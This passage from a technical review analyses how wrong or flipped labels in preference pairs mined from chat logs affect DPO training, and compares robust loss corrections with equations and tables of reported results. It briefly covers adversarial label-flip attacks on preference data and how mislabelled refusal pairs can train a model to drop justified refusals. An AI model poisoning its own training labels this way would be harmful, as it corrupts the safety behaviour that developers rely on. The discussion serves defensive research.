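
$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(Y_t,x_0)-R_u(Y_{t-1},x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\text{ contains feedback}\big]>0$$

where $R_u$ is the satisfaction of user $u$, $x_0$ is the original request, and $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ are the replies before and after the message $x_t$. In words, replies get better on average after feedback. The paper lists its own exceptions. The model may misunderstand the feedback, the message may move the task forward instead of asking for a revision, or the user may have changed their mind.

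An average improvement is a much weaker claim than improvement in every pair. UPSHIFT averages over a user's sessions before it changes anything, so a few failed revisions do little damage, whereas DPO treats the later reply as better in each before-and-after pair. The premise is also about the user's own satisfaction, so the low win rates on original requests do not refute it. The user with the broken boiler would have preferred the short note from the start, however a reward model that saw only the request scored it. UPSHIFT has not confirmed the premise for real people, since its personalisation experiment used 40 simulated users.

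Automated judges may also be poor at recognising a successful fix. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models each revise 1,000 real replies that had drawn negative feedback, once with access to the feedback and once without. Access raised the share of revisions that addressed the user's point from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged which revision was better in the cases where only the one made with feedback had succeeded. It chose the successful revision in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

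If Liu and colleagues' reward model shares this weakness, its win rates understate how often later replies improve. The evidence is not conclusive, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another model to decide which revisions had succeeded, and on real conversations its decisions agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). The standard for success was much more reliable (a kappa of 0.81) in their parallel test on answers they had deliberately corrupted, where the judge picked the repaired answer in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller. The evidence is also indirect, because they studied revisions written for the experiment, not the later replies in the log.

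In the same study, a model classified the real feedback by whether it should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. A better judge would not solve this problem. One user, for example, asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A pair that marks the vegan recipe as the better answer to the original request, which did not mention a vegan diet, has the same flaw as the pair that uses the two-line note to the landlord.

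### Traces of how the pair was made

Even when the chosen response is better, the way a developer builds the pairs can let the policy learn something easier than quality. In the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback, one model wrote every chosen response and older models wrote every rejected one. Any habit that distinguishes that model from the older ones therefore predicts the label, whether or not users care about it.

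Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strongly. Take a habit that should not affect the label, such as using bullet points, and suppose that the model behind the chosen responses does it with probability $p_c$ and the model behind the rejected ones with probability $p_r$. Now guess which response in each pair is the chosen one by looking only for bullet points, and toss a coin when both responses have them or neither does. If the two responses are independent, the guess is right with probability

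$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

When bullet points are more common in the rejected responses, the guesser does equally well by picking the response without them, so in general the accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|p_c-p_r|$. With bullet points in 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, the accuracy is 75%, regardless of the number of pairs. Averages over the whole dataset can hide the effect. If the stronger model uses more headings than the weaker one in mathematics and fewer in casual chat, the two differences may cancel out overall while headings still predict the label within each topic.

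Curci and colleagues tested this with generated responses to a standard set of prompts, not with a log. The original DPO data, generated by many models and ranked by a judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Versions that took every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from a smaller one lowered it by 0.1 on average. Drawing responses from more models recovered part of the difference, even without a judge. But the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 developers also took chosen responses from a large Qwen model and rejected responses from a small one, so a fixed pair of models does not always spoil the data.

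Length is the most obvious of these traces, but removing length differences may not be enough. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built safety pairs from curated prompts, with GPT-4o writing the chosen responses and the model in training writing the rejected ones. A simple linear classifier could tell the chosen and rejected responses apart almost perfectly. In another dataset, where the chosen responses came from existing human-labelled data, the researchers matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The trained model still complied with 49% of harmful requests, compared with 51% before the lengths were matched. Removing formatting marks did not help either, and the researchers never identified the features responsible.

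Even when one model writes both responses, its instructions for each may differ. In WildFeedback's on-policy version, Shi and colleagues gave the model the user's preferences and a safety instruction only for the chosen response. A cautious phrase could therefore mark the chosen response even in conversations where safety was never at issue, much as if a different model had written it.

### Which errors more data can cure

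The flip rate is the share of pairs whose chosen and rejected responses are swapped. Suppose short answers are better for some kind of request, and 20% of the pairs comparing short answers with long ones are flipped at random. In a sample of 100 such pairs, about 80 will favour the short answer, give or take four. In a sample of 10,000, about 80% still will, give or take 0.4 percentage points. The extra data remove doubt about the direction of the preference, but they do not correct any individual label, and the preference still looks weaker than it is.

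More data can make up for wrong labels only if the mistakes are unrelated to the content of the responses. If 200 pairs in a dataset of 10,000 are flipped, they hardly matter when they are spread evenly. But if they are among the 250 pairs that involve a refusal, the policy will learn that refusing is wrong. A dataset ten times as large would not correct this if the same proportion of refusal pairs were flipped.

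By this test, construction artefacts and praise for unsafe answers are systematic errors, because they bias the labels in the same direction every time. Misread messages are partly random, because a detector will misread odd phrasing after good and bad replies alike. They become systematic when the detector mistakes a change of subject for a complaint, which penalises replies that completed the task. Missing copies are harmless to a ranking if users are equally willing to copy every satisfying reply, and systematic if they are not. Failed revisions probably vary a good deal between conversations, but some flaws in the later replies, such as an apology or reliance on a detail missing from the prompt, will recur across many pairs.

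Peng and colleagues found some evidence that users' individual quirks average out. They trained reward models on datasets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other, and the dataset with more users consistently gave the better model. Adding people does not remove a bias they all share. On MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by real annotators, *BA-DPO* (2026) found that DPO made answers 68 to 96 tokens longer than the reference policy's, depending on model size. Some of the extra length may have been useful. A method designed to handle disagreement between annotators left the length unchanged, because the annotators shared the bias towards longer answers.

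WildReward gives the clearest measurement of how a small systematic error in the labels affects a reward model. Its final dataset contains about 186,000 labelled replies from real WildChat conversations. Before training, Peng and colleagues used a model to find complaints about justified refusals and correct the labels, which changed about 572 of them (0.3%). They also trained a second reward model without this correction. On test pairs where refusing was the right response, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% without the correction. On pairs where the request was harmless and the model should have helped, it rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, which suggests that the uncorrected labels had trained the second reward model to give all kinds of refusals lower scores.

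## What do wrong labels do to DPO?

Peng and colleagues could test their reward model on refusals before anyone trained a policy with it. DPO has no separate reward model to test, so a wrong label changes the policy directly.

### How hard each pair pulls

DPO's loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Training follows the gradient of this loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each of the policy's parameters. The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, which equals $\sigma(-m)$. The margin depends on the parameters only through the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses, because the reference policy is frozen. Multiplying the two parts together gives

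$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g^+-g^-\big]$$

Here $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response. The terms in brackets raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected response, and $\sigma(-m)$ scales both effects. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) write this weight as $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label under the policy's implied reward. Rafailov and colleagues included the weight because the language model degenerated when they tried a simpler loss without it.

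The weight is largest for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order, and a pair with a flipped label looks like one of these. Suppose the policy has learned to favour the better response by a margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair has weight $\sigma(-2)=0.12$. If the label is flipped, the margin is −2 and the weight is 0.88, about seven times as large. The last column of the table shows flipped pairs' share of the total weight when they make up 20% of the data.

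| Margin in favour of the better response | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if it is flipped | Flipped pairs' share of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 93% |

### Where the margin settles

The two pulls balance at some point between the second and third rows. Suppose the dataset contains many similar pairs, everyone would agree on the better response, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. If the policy gives all these pairs the same margin, it stops moving when

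$$0.8\,\sigma(-m)=0.2\,\sigma(m)$$

Since $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m)=e^{m}$, the solution is $m=\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. For a general flip rate $\varepsilon$, the solution is $m=\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, which falls to zero when $\varepsilon$ reaches 50%. With no flips, there is no balance point, and the margin keeps growing until training stops.

This result is fairly reassuring because the policy still favours the better response. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 1.39 means the policy has multiplied the odds of the better response over the worse one by $4^{10}$, or about a million, relative to the reference policy.

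Real preferences are rarely unanimous, and flipped labels weaken divided preferences too. By Xu and colleagues' formula, if a fraction $p$ of people prefer one response, the recorded labels favour it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$. With 20% flips, a 70% preference looks like 62%, and the balance point drops from 0.85 to 0.49. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) analyses this kind of shift in DPO's optimum.

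### One label per pair

The balance depends on the policy treating similar pairs alike. But a mined pair normally appears in the data only once, and a model with billions of parameters can distinguish it from similar pairs by its wording. The policy can therefore lower its loss on a flipped pair by memorising it, while still ranking similar pairs correctly. The gradient pushes the policy towards this, because the weight on correctly labelled pairs shrinks as the policy learns them, while a flipped pair keeps nearly its full weight until it is memorised.

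Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) take this reasoning to its limit in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B, but the dataset holds only one label for the pair. That label will probably favour A, making the preference in the data 100%. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the policy that fits this label best gives B a probability of zero. A higher beta reduces the shift in probability needed for any given margin, but it doesn't prevent this outcome, because the best-fitting margin and the shift it requires are both infinite. The KL penalty built into DPO therefore loses its effect. If the label comes from the other 20% of people, the best-fitting policy will never write the response that most people prefer.

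Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a squared loss with a finite target margin and penalises overshooting it. They also suggest that a separate reward model offers some protection, because in practice it never fits such labels perfectly. Their argument applies to the best possible fit, though, and training usually stops well before that, which they acknowledge can limit the problem. Their experiments used simple artificial examples, not language models.

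It is also hard to tell from a single label whether it is wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that if a label is equally likely to be sound or flipped, a detector that knows the true margin $d$ between the two responses still misjudges it at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ of the time. That is 12% for a margin of 2 and 27% for a margin of 1. A real detector would also have to estimate the margin.

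### Measured damage

Luo and colleagues also measured how flipped labels affect plain DPO. They took 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a strong language model rated other models' responses, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these pairs for two epochs (passes through the data), with beta set to 0.01. They then used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. The win rates below are averaged over three runs and shown next to the balance points from the simple calculation.

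| Labels flipped | Balance point for a unanimous preference | Win rate against DPO on original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 50.0% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 45.9% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 41.7% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 34.5% |

These flips were artificial, and none of the data came from a log. The original labels presumably contained some errors too, so the first row does not represent perfectly labelled data. The decline steepens from about four points at each of the first two steps to seven at the third.

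Even the model trained with 30% of labels flipped was probably better than the one Luo and colleagues started from. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reports that the same kind of Qwen model, before any preference training, won 21.6% of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts against a model trained with DPO for one epoch.

Memorisation does not seem to explain most of this damage, because it should have made results worse after a second pass over the same wrong labels, and they were better. Luo and colleagues report win rates of only 29.3–30.4% after one epoch for plain DPO and two losses that use the known flip rate. After two epochs, plain DPO averaged 40.7% across the three flip rates. However, memorisation may need more than two passes, and Luo and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and so leaves less capacity for memorising individual pairs.

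Other tests suggest that the damage depends heavily on the data. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Anthropic's persona data, which consist of statements that a model with a given trait would or would not endorse. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, trained for two epochs, and measured how often the model ranked the two responses correctly on new statements. Moderate noise reduced accuracy only a little for a trait whose positive and negative statements the model represented very differently. For a trait with more similar representations, accuracy fell almost linearly as noise increased. IPO and another loss, SLiC, showed similar patterns.

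The same labels also harmed some models more than others. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated the two kinds of statement most clearly and was least harmed by the noise, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did worst on both. A developer can therefore check for this risk before training by measuring how far apart the starting model places the preferred and rejected examples.

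Im and Li also find that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of pairs a developer needs grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ when the examples are poorly separated. That means about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20% as with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 40%. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that extra data is unlikely to remove the noise in human preferences. Im and Li's guarantee covers only short training, before the loss has moved far from its starting value, so it does not rule out memorisation later.

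Wrong labels affect ranking accuracy less than they affect the quality of generated answers. At a margin of 0.85, the policy still ranks the pair correctly, but it has moved less towards the better response than it would have with clean labels. Estimates of the effect on generated answers also vary. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could cut the win rate by 30%, a much larger drop than Luo and colleagues found.

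Some labels are wrong because neither response is better. DPO has no label for a tie, so it pushes the model towards whichever response is labelled as chosen. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of their UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally rated responses. Their method can treat a pair as a tie, and its lead over plain DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. This suggests that ties do real harm, although this test was also artificial. A log could produce many such pairs, for instance whenever a model apologises and then repeats its mistake.

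Mined pairs may also have far more flipped labels than these tests covered. The rankings from Liu and colleagues' reward model contradicted 42% of the before-and-after labels from LMSYS when its input included the complaint, and 75% when it did not. If those rankings were all correct, the balance points would be 0.32 and −1.10. In the second case, DPO would learn to prefer the replies that users had complained about.

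### What a log adds to flipped labels

Flipping labels in a curated dataset leaves the responses unchanged, but the responses in a log are often also off-policy, meaning that the model being trained didn't generate them. DPO changes the probability of the two texts in each pair. If the policy would almost never have written the rejected reply, making that reply even rarer does little for future users.

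In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that, in the setting they analyse, a DPO step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the comparisons. In a real network, all responses share parameters, so training on one can still affect another, but DPO directly optimises only the responses in its pairs.

They also mixed some on-policy rejected responses into UltraFeedback data and measured the trained models' length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. On-policy responses may therefore help with mined pairs, but they are unlikely to make up for poor chosen responses.

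A second problem is that DPO can make the chosen response less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. This invented example uses the same reference-policy log-probabilities as the example that introduced the margin.

| Response | Reference policy | Policy in training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −45 | −3 |
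| Rejected | −40 | −60 | −20 |

With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−3 + 20) = 1.7 and the loss is 0.17. In the earlier example, where the chosen response became more likely, the margin was only 1 and the loss was 0.31. This result is therefore better by DPO's loss, even though the policy is now about 20 times less likely to write the chosen response.

Lambert calls this preference displacement. He reports a hypothesis that the lost probability goes to kinds of text outside the training data. He adds that the practical effect is not well understood, but that it may be one reason methods that generate new responses during training can do better than DPO. Mined pairs could be especially prone to the problem when the chosen response is a light rewrite of the rejected one. The two then share most of their words, so lowering the probability of the rejected response will probably lower that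 of the chosen one too.

The third addition is systematic error. Xu and colleagues argue that the chance of a wrong label depends on what the responses contain, but that earlier work on noisy preferences mostly assumes a fixed flip rate. In the earlier example, 200 of the 250 refusal pairs had flipped labels, so their flip rate is 80% and their balance point is $\ln(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$. DPO would learn to avoid justified refusals as firmly as it would learn a correct preference with 20% of its labels flipped.

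At that balance point, each of the 50 correct refusal pairs has a gradient weight of 0.8 and each flipped pair has a weight of 0.2. A higher weight means that the policy's preference conflicts more with the label, so a developer who deleted the highest-weight pairs as likely mistakes would delete the correct ones.

Luo and colleagues compared random and systematic label flips in simulations with a simple linear model, where they knew the true preference. With correct labels, the learned direction was about 9 degrees from the true one. Random flips raised the error to 22 degrees, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The error was 34 degrees when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. That simulation also used less symmetrical data, so the systematic flips may not account for the whole difference.

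### Good responses or correct labels?

Some experiments suggest that the quality of the chosen response matters more to DPO than its contrast with the rejected one. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on different combinations of them. The model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 before this training.

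| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 |

Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap within pairs stayed roughly constant. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Training the model only to imitate the best responses scored 35.8, close to the 37.6 from a version of DPO that paired those responses with new rejected ones from the policy. Much of what DPO learned from these pairs therefore seems to have come from imitating good text.

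*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts more weight on the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, and shows that preference training can succeed even when the chosen response is weak. The two findings are compatible, since Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs still doubled the model's score. But if the model learns mainly from the contrast, a flipped label trains it in the wrong direction, whereas if it learns mainly by imitating the chosen response, the effect of a flipped label depends mostly on how good that response is.

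Pan and colleagues did not flip any labels, so their results do not show that label accuracy is unimportant. Flipping a label puts the worse response in the chosen position, which lowers the quality of the chosen text, so the harm should depend on how bad that response is.

This would make some ways of building mined pairs safer than others. Suppose the user with the broken boiler had been happy with the formal letter, and the developer mistook a later remark for a complaint. If the chosen response were a guided rewrite by a strong model, it would still be competent, and imitating it would do the policy little harm. But if the chosen response were a later reply that had misunderstood the user, DPO would train the policy to repeat the misunderstanding.

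## Can the DPO loss be corrected for wrong labels?

A developer who knows that one label in five is wrong can adjust the loss to account for the errors without knowing which labels are wrong. Other corrections need only an upper bound on the number of errors, or only the policy's own estimates of which labels are likely to be wrong.

In what follows, $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ is DPO's loss on a pair with margin $m$. If the label is backwards, the loss should have been $\ell(-m)$.

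### One flip rate for every pair

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, mixes the two losses in proportion to the flip rate $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=0.8\,\ell(m)+0.2\,\ell(-m)$$

Label smoothing treats each label as less than certain, here 80%. The loss on a single pair is then lowest at a margin of $\ln 4=1.39$, so pushing the margin towards infinity no longer reduces the loss. But smoothing doesn't correct the wrong labels. If 20% of the labels on a set of similar pairs are wrong, the errors have already weakened the preference to 80%, and smoothing weakens it further to $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$. The margin then settles at 0.75, compared with 1.39 under plain DPO.

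Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead, and rescale the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\tfrac43\,\ell(m)-\tfrac13\,\ell(-m)\quad\text{at }\varepsilon=0.2$$

To see why this works, let $m$ be the margin under the correct label. The log records that label with probability 0.8 and the reverse with probability 0.2, so the expected loss is

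$$0.8\big[\tfrac43\ell(m)-\tfrac13\ell(-m)\big]+0.2\big[\tfrac43\ell(-m)-\tfrac13\ell(m)\big]=\ell(m)$$

The reversed terms cancel, leaving the loss that clean labels would have given. The same algebra works for any flip rate below 50%.

The correction increases the loss's variance. Since $\ell(m)-\ell(-m)=-m$, the robust loss on a pair takes one of two values that are $|m|/(1-2\varepsilon)$ apart, and its variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)m^2/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The table gives this variance at a margin of 1, where the clean loss is 0.31.

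| Flip rate | Weight on the recorded label's loss | Weight on the reversed loss | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 |
| 40% | 3.00 | −2.00 | 6.00 |
| 45% | 5.50 | −4.50 | 24.75 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division keeps the variance bounded without changing the best policy. But it also shrinks the useful signal, so the developer still needs more data. They estimate about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor that Im and Li found.

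The guarantee also applies to an average over many labels, but each mined pair has only one. On a single pair, $\tfrac43\ell(m)-\tfrac13\ell(-m)$ keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. Robust DPO pushes the margin up harder than plain DPO on every pair, including the flipped ones. It relies on the correctly labelled pairs to outweigh the flipped ones, which may not happen if the policy can memorise pairs one by one.

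A third option is to put the mixture inside the logarithm, as $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$. This is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded label when the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss that equals it apart from a constant, and call their method unbiased DPO (UDPO). The next table compares how strongly each loss updates the policy on a pair at $\varepsilon=0.2$. A negative margin means the policy disagrees with the label.

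| Loss | Margin −4 | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Robust DPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| UDPO, before rescaling | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Only UDPO nearly ignores a label that the policy firmly contradicts. Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does not change UDPO's best policy. This would be very useful for a log, but the proof assumes that everyone agrees on which response is better. If 70% of people prefer one response and no labels are wrong, a developer who assumes that 20% of labels are flipped will train the policy towards an 83% preference for that response.

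In tests with artificially flipped labels, robust DPO usually beats plain DPO, but conservative DPO usually does not. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. The gap was smaller in Luo and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, where both corrections used the true flip rate. With 30% of the labels flipped, robust DPO won 40.0% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels, plain DPO won 34.5% and conservative DPO won 29.9%.

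Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare trained models with their starting model. They averaged the results over two curated datasets, Anthropic's HH dialogues and Reddit summaries, with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 71.4% of comparisons after plain DPO, 70.7% after conservative DPO, 84.7% after robust DPO and 85.9% after UDPO. On HH with no added flips, UDPO led plain DPO by 90.8% to 85.4%. That result is closer to a test on natural errors because the original labels already contain some, but those errors come from annotators, not interaction logs.

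### A different flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues use the same likelihood but let the flip rate $\varepsilon$ vary between pairs. A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon$ from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect on the policy. Above 50%, the gradient reverses and pushes the policy towards the response labelled as worse.

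In principle, this could make the refusal pairs in the earlier example usable, even though 80% of their labels were wrong, but it is difficult to find out that the rate is 80%. Xu and colleagues' formula for how often the recorded labels favour a response, $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$, gives the same value when the true preference $p$ is replaced by $1-p$ and the flip rate $\varepsilon$ by $1-\varepsilon$. A log in which everyone values justified refusals but 80% of the labels are flipped therefore looks the same as one in which nobody values them and 20% are flipped.

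Identifying wrong labels requires information other than the labels themselves. Xu and colleagues' regression could provide it if it learned from other pairs that, say, very long responses are mislabelled more often, but none of its features describes whether a refusal was justified. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by correcting for justified refusals in the data instead of the loss.

### Preparing for the worst case

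Distributionally robust optimisation avoids estimating a flip rate by minimising the worst loss over all datasets within some distance of the real one. Dr. DPO, the method in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), measures that distance with a KL divergence. Kim and colleagues object that such methods also guard against changes in the prompts and responses, which a developer can observe. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets only the preference vary.

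DPO-PRO takes the probability $q$ that the first response is better, as estimated from the data, and replaces it with whichever value within $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ of $q$ gives the highest loss, where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. With $q=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$, the shift is 0.14. If the policy already favours the first response, training treats the 70% preference as roughly 56%, which discourages overconfidence. At $q=1$ the shift is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. Pairs mined from logs normally have a single yes-or-no label, so the method would have no effect on them unless the developer first smoothed the labels or got probabilities from a model that judges each pair.

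The evidence for both methods is mixed. Dr. DPO did well in Wang and colleagues' comparison, averaging 85.3% on the Llama model. Yet Cho and colleagues found that it won only 50.3% of comparisons against plain DPO over 57 combinations of curated dataset, model and benchmark. Kim and colleagues simulated flips in UltraFeedback and used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses:

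| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, three settings of $\rho$ | 27.2–32.6% | 27.0–27.8% | 22.0–24.1% |

DPO-PRO came last at every setting when 30% of labels were flipped, although Kim and colleagues write that it outperforms the other methods at all noise levels on these measures. Its lead at 60% is less impressive than it looks, because most labels are wrong at that level and a method can win simply by learning less from them.

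Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. If $g$ is the bracketed difference of gradients in the DPO formula, a correct label contributes $-\beta\sigma(-m)g$ and a flipped one contributes $\beta\sigma(m)g$. Because $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, a flip always changes the gradient by $\beta g$. They analyse simple policies in which each response's score is linear in fixed features, so $g$ stays constant during training. A developer can therefore calculate in advance how much damage each flip could do, and remove the $K$ most dangerous pairs, or give them less weight, without knowing whether anyone has flipped them.

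Trimming was tested on 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped. When the flipped pairs were exactly those with the highest danger scores, trimming reduced the KL divergence between the trained policy and one trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best possible case, because trimming then removes every flipped pair. Against an attack designed to steer the policy towards a chosen target, trimming with an added penalty on drift reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. If the errors are unrelated to the danger scores, trimming discards data without lowering the flip rate. It also removes the pairs whose responses differ most, and in a log many of these may be the informative ones.

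### Letting the policy judge the labels

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If the policy gives the recorded preference a probability $p$, the method models the chance of seeing that label as $wp+(1-w)(1-p)$. A weight of 1 gives plain DPO, 0.5 gives the pair no effect on training, and 0 reverses the label. Without a penalty, the weight would fall to 0 for every pair with $p$ below 0.5, so the method adds one that holds most weights at exactly 1. The first 7% of updates use plain DPO. After that, the method lowers the weight only of pairs whose margin is clearly negative compared with the usual spread of margins.

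Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO uses similar evidence. It compares each pair's margin with a running average and blends the ordinary loss, the loss with the labels swapped, and a third loss that keeps the margin near zero in case the responses are tied.

The table shows how often each method beat DPO trained on the original labels in Luo and colleagues' UltraFeedback test. They trained all the models for two epochs.

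| Labels flipped | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

Training on flipped labels gave better results at every flip rate than plain DPO did on the original labels. The apparent rise for RW-DPO is within the variation between runs (standard deviation 2.9 points at 30% flips).

Errors in the original labels may partly explain the methods' lead, since both were already ahead with no added flips. But these errors can't explain why both methods' results held up as more flips were added.

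RW-DPO also missed most of the errors. At 30% flips, it lowered the weight of 18% of the pairs. Half of these were really flipped, and they made up 30% of all the flips. Among the pairs left at full weight, about 26% still had the wrong label. Judging by how plain DPO declines with noise, reducing wrong labels from 30% to 26% should add about three points, but RW-DPO finished more than 20 points ahead of plain DPO. The three-point estimate is too low, because the pairs RW-DPO caught were among those with the most influence on training. PLC-DPO's results are harder to explain, since by Luo and colleagues' measurement its corrections fell on flipped and correct pairs alike. However, they had to reconstruct those corrections from the final model, and Cho and colleagues report better detection. With 20% of labels corrupted, PLC-DPO's flip score was higher for a corrupted pair than for an uncorrupted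 one 73% of the time.

A more likely reason is that both methods move the policy further in the same amount of training. After one epoch on the original labels, RW-DPO won 48.8% of comparisons against two-epoch DPO, while one-epoch DPO won 37.8%. Plain DPO gained 12 points from its second epoch and may not have finished improving. Reducing the influence of pairs whose labels disagree with the policy lets the rest push it further in the direction it has already taken, which is nearly the opposite of regularisation. Scale alone does not explain the effect, because Cho and colleagues found that rescaling the margins produced little of PLC-DPO's gain on unflipped data. Removing the reversed loss eliminated most of the gain, which could mean either that this loss corrects natural errors or that it amplifies the policy's existing preferences.

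The choice of judge also matters. Luo and colleagues used only one reward model to compare answers, and RW-DPO did worse on a second measure. With 30% of labels flipped, it ranked 61.2% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 65.3% for plain DPO and 66.9% for conservative DPO, which had the lowest win rate. Cho and colleagues tried a second judge, but only on models trained without added flips. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred PLC-DPO's answers to plain DPO's on 61% of one set of 80 prompts, compared with 77% for the reward model. Some of the advantage therefore remained with a different judge, but nobody has repeated that check on RW-DPO or on training with flipped labels. Until someone also trains plain DPO for longer, the result is as much evidence of a weak baseline as of resistance to errors.

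### Would the corrections work on a log?

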